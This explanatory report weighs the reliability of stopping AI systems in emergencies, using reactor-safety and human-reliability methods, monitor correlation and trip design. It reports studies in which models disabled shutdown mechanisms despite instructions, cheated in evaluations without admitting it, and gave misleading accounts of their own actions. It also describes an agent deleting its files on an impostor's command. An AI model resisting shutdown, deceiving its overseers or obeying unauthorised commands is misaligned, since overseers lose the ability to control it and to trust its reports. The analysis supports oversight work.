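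Some of these harms also fall on society. Businesses now rely on AI for daily work, and a sudden shutdown could interrupt a hospital or a power company. McEachran advises organisations to have a plan for losing access. A stop does less harm when customers have a backup, so the company can justify stopping on weaker evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials also consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving its users to an earlier version.

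Fines can offset the incentive to keep a system running only if they are large enough. The bill's maximum penalty for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from its system would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The government could also go to court, and open defiance would harm the company's reputation. But the bill's cap does not rise with a company's turnover, as the EU's fine does.

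The penalties also apply only after an order or a breach of the rules. The bill does not reward a company for stopping its system early on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong, which is the decision people are most reluctant to make.

### How an AI system differs from a reactor

An AI system is easier to stop than a reactor in one respect. A reactor needs cooling after a trip, whereas a model that loses power just stops. Interrupting an agent halfway through moving a company's records can still leave them in disorder, but the user can often limit the damage by keeping a backup.

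Speed makes an AI system harder to stop. The accident at Three Mile Island developed over more than two hours, long enough for somebody new to arrive and ask a question. An AI agent can delete hundreds of emails while its user looks for the stop button. At that speed, a person can't usefully react to each action, but can approve actions beforehand or limit what the agent may do.

An AI system may also have many copies. A reactor is in one place, while the same model can run in several data centres and inside the products of hundreds of companies. One company can stop all the copies on its own servers with a single action, as Anthropic did in June. Stopping every copy is harder when different organisations control them. If ten organisations each have a 90% chance of stopping their copy in time, independently of one another, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time. A developer that has published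 its model for anyone to download can't withdraw it at all.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips could be built to stop working unless an authority sent them a message every minute. Withholding the message would stop every copy of the AI on those chips. A lost connection would also stop the AI instead of leaving it running, but communication failures would then cause spurious trips. No person could reliably send a message every minute, so a computer would have to do it, and somebody would still have to notice the danger and decide to withhold the message.

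Unlike a faulty reactor gauge, which misleads operators by accident, an AI system may mislead the people watching it in ways that help it finish its task. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a simple task and warned them that they would be shut down before finishing it. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism even when they were instructed not to interfere with it, in certain versions of the test up to 97% of the time. Perez notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every leading model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably admitted it.

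These results come from tests, and small changes in the instructions can alter them a great deal, but they bear directly on the second step. Users often ask an agent what it is doing, and its answer may be wrong for the same reason that its actions are. Ten reviewers who read the agent's summary would be no more independent than the people on the Deepwater Horizon who trusted one pressure test, so reviewers need records that the agent can't change.

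Finally, there is no agreed alarm threshold for an AI system. Engineers can work out from the physics of a reactor what pressure should trip it and what water level calls for feed-and-bleed, but it isn't obvious what to measure in an AI system. An overseer might count blocked actions, unexpected network connections or attempts to get around a restriction, but any of these can have an innocent explanation. Without a threshold, the person on duty has to decide during the emergency both what the evidence means and how much of it is enough to justify a shutdown. In June the government and Anthropic looked at the same bypass and disagreed about both.

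## Estimating and improving the human link in an AI stop

Hardly anyone has counted how often people fail to stop an AI system in time, so any estimate has to start from guesses. Working through an estimate is still useful, because some of the guesses affect the result far more than others.

Suppose a company runs a service in which AI agents tidy customers' records. At 2 a.m. some of the agents start deleting records they should keep. An alert goes to the phone of the on-call engineer, who is asleep at home and can stop the whole service with one command. The figures below are illustrative, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded and that there is plenty of time.

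| Step | How it might fail | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The engineer sleeps through the alert | 0.05 |
| Understand | The engineer blames a slow database | 0.1 |
| Decide | The engineer waits for more evidence, or for a manager | 0.1 |
| Act | The engineer stops the wrong service | 0.005 |
| Switch | The command has no effect | 0.0001 |

The stop works only if all five go right:

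$$P(\text{failure}) = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.995 \times 0.9999 = 0.234$$

The stop fails about 23% of the time. A perfect switch would rescue only about 1 attempt in 13,000. Changing one input at a time gives these totals:

| Input changed | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21.4% | 27.5% |
| Understand | 19.2% | 31.9% |
| Decide | 19.2% | 31.9% |
| Act | 23.3% | 23.8% |
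| Switch | 23.4% | 23.5% |

Understanding and deciding matter most here partly because their guessed values are the largest. The result for the switch depends less on the guess, since the total would rise only to 23.8% even if the guess were 50 times too low.

These failure estimates may be too low for somebody who has just woken up. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, a conference paper for chemical engineers, estimate that fatigue can multiply error rates by up to 20. If fatigue only doubled the chances of failure in understanding and deciding, the total chance of failure would be 40%.

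The estimate also leaves out the fifth step, which is keeping the system off. Cloud software often restarts a program that stops unexpectedly, and a colleague may switch the service back on because customers are complaining. A 2% chance that either happens brings the total to 25%.

Time can matter more than any of these inputs. Suppose engineers who respond correctly take a median of 10 minutes from alert to command, with a spread of 0.7, as in the earlier time-reliability examples.

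| Time window | Chance of being too late | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.5% | 24% |
| 30 minutes | 6% | 28% |
| 20 minutes | 16% | 36% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 62% |
| 5 minutes | 84% | 88% |
| 1 minute | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In this model, extra time beyond an hour barely lowers the total probability of failure, because the other failures keep it at 23%. Below 10 minutes, the total depends almost entirely on how much time is available.

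### What industry lets itself assume

Chemical companies have a rule of thumb for how often this kind of response fails. In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each independent safeguard fails, using rough powers of ten. An operator who responds to an alarm can count as one safeguard. According to Bridges and Clark, the usual figure is a 0.1 chance of failure, provided that the operator has at least 20 minutes and can finish the whole response in time. Some companies accept 10 or even 5 minutes if everything happens in a control room. Using 0.01 instead requires a full human reliability analysis, better equipment, and usually more than 40 minutes for the operator to respond.

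Other authorities allow about the same. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) quotes the guidance to IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. Under that guidance, a company may claim that an alarm and its operator reduce a risk by up to a factor of 10 without meeting the standard, provided it documents the response, shows that there is enough time and trains the operator. For any larger claim, the sensor, alarm, person and final valve together count as a safety system that has to meet the standard. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the same threshold in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. It gives a 1 in 10 chance of failure as typical for a well-designed system and 1 in 100 as the best that exceptional care might achieve.

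The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a method that works in powers of ten can give only a few figures. Bridges and Clark think the true figure under ideal conditions is nearer 0.05, which analysts round up to 0.1.

The on-call engineer probably wouldn't qualify for even this much credit. Guidance from Purdue University requires the alarm to be somewhere that is always staffed, which rules out a phone beside a bed. HSE cites industry guidance that a safety alarm should be independent of the system controlling the process, and should have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. If the response isn't in a written procedure, Bridges and Clark assume that the operator will fail every time.

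They also don't count anyone from the group that caused the problem, including supervisors, because colleagues come to trust one another. They make an exception for a second response that is well separated in time or place, or that follows a repeated alarm. If the engineer's team gave the agents permission to delete records, a strict analyst would want somebody outside the team to be able to stop the agents.

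If the service goes dangerously wrong twice a year, an engineer with the standard credit of a 10% failure rate would fail to stop it about once every five years. At 23%, the engineer would fail about once every two years. To get below 10%, the engineer would need failure rates of about 1% for noticing the problem and about 4% each for understanding it and deciding what to do.

Nuclear regulators are stricter about the first minutes. Under ONR's 30-minute rule, a design shouldn't depend on operators during the first 30 minutes of an accident. The rule is based on the idea that errors are most likely just after the trouble starts, when people are under stress and don't yet know what is happening, rather than on measurements of how long operators need. ONR starts the clock when the operators receive the signal, while the association of western European regulators starts it when the fault occurs.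 International guidance gives 60 minutes as an example for work outside the control room. These rules apply to plant design, and a plant's risk assessment can still use realistic response times.

An AI company that adopted the rule would have to build a service that could not do serious harm in half an hour with nobody watching. An agent that can delete records or move money would need tight limits on its actions or an automatic trip.

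ONR does allow exceptions. A crane driver may get credit for a quick response because the driver is already working the crane, few faults are possible, and the right response to all of them is to stop. An AI company can't easily keep an engineer so closely involved, but it can make "stop" the right response to a particular alert.

### Agreeing on the threshold and practising

The company could write a rule that the engineer must stop the service if the agents delete more than 500 records in a minute without a matching customer request. The engineer would no longer have to find the cause or ask a manager first. Suppose this cuts the chance of failure to 0.05 for understanding and 0.02 for deciding.

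Drills help with other parts. They might reduce failures of understanding to 0.05 and of action to 0.002, but somebody who has practised the command a dozen times may still hesitate to use it. These are the totals, again with illustrative inputs:

| Change | Chance that the stop fails |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Drills | 19% |
| Written threshold | 12% |
| Both, with failures of understanding down to 0.03 | 10% |

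With both a written threshold and drills, the engineer just about reaches the figure that industry often assumes. The threshold helps more than the drills and takes almost no effort to write down, though choosing a good one is hard. The engineer may still not follow it. Pilots continue most unstable approaches despite a clear rule, so a 0.02 chance of failure at the decision step may be optimistic.

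Drills can also replace guesses with data. Bridges and Clark describe a simple test at chemical plants in Malaysia, Texas and Canada, in which someone handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Each test took 10 to 15 minutes. For a unit with 20 operators and 130 alarm responses, they estimate that testing every operator on every response once a year would take 2,600 tests and about 22 hours per operator, around 1% of working time.

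An AI company would need far less. Twelve engineers who each practised five scenarios twice a year would complete 120 drills a year, which would take 30 hours at 15 minutes each. By the formula used earlier for simulator crews, 29 drills in a row without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that engineers fail less than 10% of the time under drill conditions. If the true rate were 23%, the company would soon find out, because 29 drills would produce about seven failures.

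The card test skips the first step, because the operator already knows there is an alarm. A better drill would plant a fault in a copy of the service, without warning, and let the alert reach the engineer's phone at night. It still couldn't reproduce the fear of shutting off paying customers by mistake.

### Letting the system stop itself

An automatic trip could apply the same limit of 500 deletions without waiting for the engineer. Its circuits or code may be very reliable, but it can respond only to what it measures. Suppose it catches 70% of dangerous episodes and the original engineer, with the 23% failure rate, must stop the rest. How much the trip helps depends on whether the engineer also tends to fail in the episodes it misses.

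| Engineer's failure rate when the trip misses | Stop fails overall |
|---|---|
| 23% (independent) | 7% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 78% (all the engineer's failures are among these episodes) | 23% |

The middle row seems the most believable. Both can easily catch an agent that deletes thousands of records at once, but both may miss one that slowly alters a few important records. In the last row, the trip adds only speed.

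Speed can be the main reason for having an automatic trip. If harm becomes irreversible after a minute, the engineer almost never arrives in time, and a trip that catches 70% of episodes cuts the failure rate from nearly 100% to 30%. Warning signs may also come too late for people to act on but early enough for software. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of an agent's violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened, though an agent may take those steps in seconds.

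Suppose spurious trips stop the service once a month and cost $50,000 each, or $600,000 a year. With two dangerous episodes a year and the figures in the middle row of the table, the trip prevents about 0.17 unstopped episodes a year. It is worth having if an unstopped episode costs more than about $3.6 million. If the trip only paused the agents, at $5,000 each time, the break-even cost would fall to $360,000.

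*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) argues for keeping people in the response because they can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. Suppose the engineer has two minutes to cancel each trip, and cancels half the false trips but also 5% of the genuine ones. Each year this saves $300,000 and adds 0.07 unstopped episodes, so the cancel button is worthwhile only if an unstopped episode costs less than about $4.3 million.

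ONR doesn't want such a button in a reactor. It says operators should be able to start a safety system early, but not disable it while the signal that triggered it persists. This rule makes sense when the possible loss is enormous, and it would have prevented the operators at Three Mile Island from cutting the injection while the signal for it persisted. HSE adds that a trip shouldn't normally reset itself. For the agent service, that would mean turning off automatic restarts after a trip.

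Mark Nitzberg suggested to Hall that AI chips could use a keep-alive signal, with the system stopping when it no longer receives the signal. A reactor already works a little like this, since cutting the power drops the control rods.

At the agent service, the company might require the on-call engineer to renew the service's permission to run every hour. The service would then stop if the engineer was asleep or couldn't log in. Even if this removed every failure to notice and to act, the stop would still fail 19% of the time, because an engineer who misunderstood the problem or decided to wait would keep renewing. If the engineer does nothing at all in half of the failures to decide, those cases also become stops, and the failure rate drops to 14.5%. Renewing may also become a habit after a few hundred quiet nights, and the engineer would then be no more likely to notice a problem than before.

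An hourly signal also allows an average of half an hour of harm before the next renewal is due. A computer could send the signal every minute instead, but if the network lost 1 message in 100,000, a system that stopped at the first missed message would have about five spurious trips a year. Waiting for three missed messages would avoid nearly all of these if the losses were independent. But real network failures often last several minutes, so waiting would prevent fewer spurious trips than that, and it would delay every real stop.

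### Does an AI monitor multiply reliability?

Another model can watch the agents, and it doesn't get tired. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that even a mediocre AI monitor adds a lot of safety. If a person catches 80% of hazards and the AI catches 70%, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. For a tired person who catches half, adding the AI reduces the share of hazards missed from 50% to 15%.

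The multiplication is valid only if the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. With THERP's formula for high dependence, the AI would miss 65% of the hazards that the person missed, so both would miss 13% of all hazards. If the AI missed everything the person missed, the figure would stay at 20%. Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, but expects them to be rare when the AI only advises, because people and AI fail for different reasons. That could be right, and if the AI were especially good at catching what people overlook, both could miss fewer than 6%.

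But having a monitor may also change how carefully the person looks. In the automation-bias experiment described earlier, students missed 3% of events without a computer aid and 41% of the events that the aid didn't flag. If such an aid overlooked 30% of events, and the students responded to everything it did flag, they would miss 12% overall, four times as many as without it. The aid would have to overlook fewer than about 7% of events to reduce the overall miss rate. Professionals may be more careful than students, but a company should measure what its engineers catch with the monitor running and use that figure in the multiplication, not their record without it.

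An AI that monitors another AI may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same architecture or from the same provider tended to make more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

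More monitors don't necessarily solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine leading models from seven families and found that together they gave only about as much information as two independent judges. If nine monitors each miss 30% of hazards independently, all nine miss the same one about once in 50,000 times. If they behave like two, they do so 9% of the time. (This is a loose comparison, since Kohli's judges assessed whether one sentence follows from another, and nobody was trying to hide anything from them.)

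For the agent service, what the monitor is allowed to do matters more than these correlations. If it only sends alerts, it helps the engineer notice problems. Even if the engineer noticed every one, the stop would still fail 19% of the time, because the engineer would still have to understand the alert and act on it. If the monitor can stop the agents itself, it is an automatic trip and will sometimes stop them unnecessarily. The automatic reviewer for Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions (see the previous section). If each wrong block shut down the whole service, a service that carried out 10,000 actions a day would stop 40 times a day. A reviewer like this should therefore block only single actions, and a stricter test should decide when to stop everything.

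### Testing the switch, the system and the stop

A company could support a claim that the switch fails less than once in 10,000 uses by testing it about 30,000 times without a failure. But a certificate based on those trials would cover less than a two-thousandth of the risk, because the stop as a whole would still fail an estimated 23% of the time. To verify the whole stop, a regulator would need to send an alert to a real engineer at an inconvenient hour and check whether the service went down.

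Some researchers hope to make the system itself accept being stopped, and Perez reviews this work. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a system that learns from rewards can learn to avoid or seek interruptions, and that only some learning methods can be made safe to interrupt. Thornley proved that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to influence whether someone presses the shutdown button, even to their own detriment. Benavoli and colleagues concluded that obeying a shutdown command must rank above every other goal, because no finite penalty for disobeying would be large enough.

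This disposition is much harder to verify than a switch. A switch that worked yesterday will usually work today, but a model's behaviour can depend on how an instruction is worded. Schlatter and colleagues found that most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it appeared in the developer's standing instructions than when it appeared in the user's message. Models also often suspect that they are being tested. In a set of more realistic and harmless situations that Perez cites, models resisted about 16% of the time, far below the 97% that some models reached in tests designed to provoke resistance, and neither figure predicts what a particular agent will do in actual use.

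An AI system can also be too obedient. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights on the instructions of a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. A test of the disposition therefore also has to check that the system refuses commands from people who have no authority to give them.

There is a good case for working on the switch first. Perez points out that a model can only produce output, which ordinary software has to carry out. If somebody revokes that software's passwords, the agent loses its access even if the model has a bad disposition, as long as the agent can't reach the controls or find another way in.

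Under either approach, someone still has to give the command to stop. A system that always obeys a stop command will keep deleting records while the engineer sleeps, so the estimate is still 23% even if the switch works perfectly.

The system's behavior also matters, because the figure of 0.0001 for the switch assumes that the system does not resist being stopped. If it defeated 5% of attempts, the total chance of failure would rise only from 23% to 27%. But if drills, thresholds and automatic trips brought all the other failures down to 1%, the total would be 6%, and most of it would come from the system's resistance. Resistance is also harder to recover from than hesitation. A second engineer may succeed where the first hesitated, but neither can use a switch that the system has disabled.

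This suggests that companies should begin with the human link, where cheap changes help most, but should still test whether agents resist being stopped, even when drills go well. These tests will matter more as agents become better at getting around their controls.

A system that stops itself doesn't have to wait for a person's command. Perez notes that the safest arrangement is sometimes for a machine to stop first and only then call a person. The engineer then decides whether to restart it, and can take an hour to check the records and ask somebody from another team. Restarting can still be a mistake, but nobody has to decide half asleep while data is disappearing.

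Vincent Conitzer has made a more radical proposal, to build an AI whose main goal is to be switched off. A system too weak to achieve this would do useful work instead, while one strong enough to escape its controls would shut itself down. The shutdown wouldn't require an engineer to notice anything, but the plan still depends on developers treating it as a warning and not building a stronger system. That is also a costly decision to stop, and developers would have to make it while facing competitors.

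### Do the numbers transfer?

These estimates may not apply to AI stops, because human reliability figures come mostly from power plants, factories and laboratories. The Energy Institute warns that a simple task might fail once in 10,000 attempts under ideal conditions and once in 10 under heavy stress or distraction. Reactor operators work in crews, in a control room designed for the job, on a plant that changes slowly, while a software engineer may be alone with a laptop, watching a system whose model changed last month. But software engineers deal with real alerts far more often than reactor crews deal with real accidents, so they may be better at some steps.

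Evidence that the methods work is mixed, even in the industries that use them. Bell and Holroyd report that an independent 1997 study found reasonable accuracy for THERP and two other methods. The Energy Institute says nobody has conclusively validated any of them, and the simulator studies found large errors on difficult tasks.

This objection undermines the 23% estimate. If the four human error figures were all three times too high, the stop would fail 8% of the time, and if they were all three times too low, it would fail 59% of the time. A company couldn't tell from this estimate whether its engineer met the usual standard of 1 in 10.

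Ordinary switch failures still matter little, because the switch contributes almost nothing at either end of that range. The conclusion about short windows also holds, since no plausible adjustment would let a sleeping engineer stop something within a minute. Monitors with the same blind spots still give less protection than their separate scores suggest, although the size of the loss has to come from tests on AI systems.

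A precise-looking number can do harm if people forget where it came from. The Energy Institute describes analysts who copied error probabilities from tables in IEC 61511 without asking whether they fitted the task, and it warns that managers come to treat such estimates as facts. Readers could misuse the illustrative figures here in the same way. The Energy Institute says a plant can instead collect its own figures from simulators and field records. An AI company is well placed to do this, since its systems can log when each alert went out, when the engineer opened it and when the service stopped.
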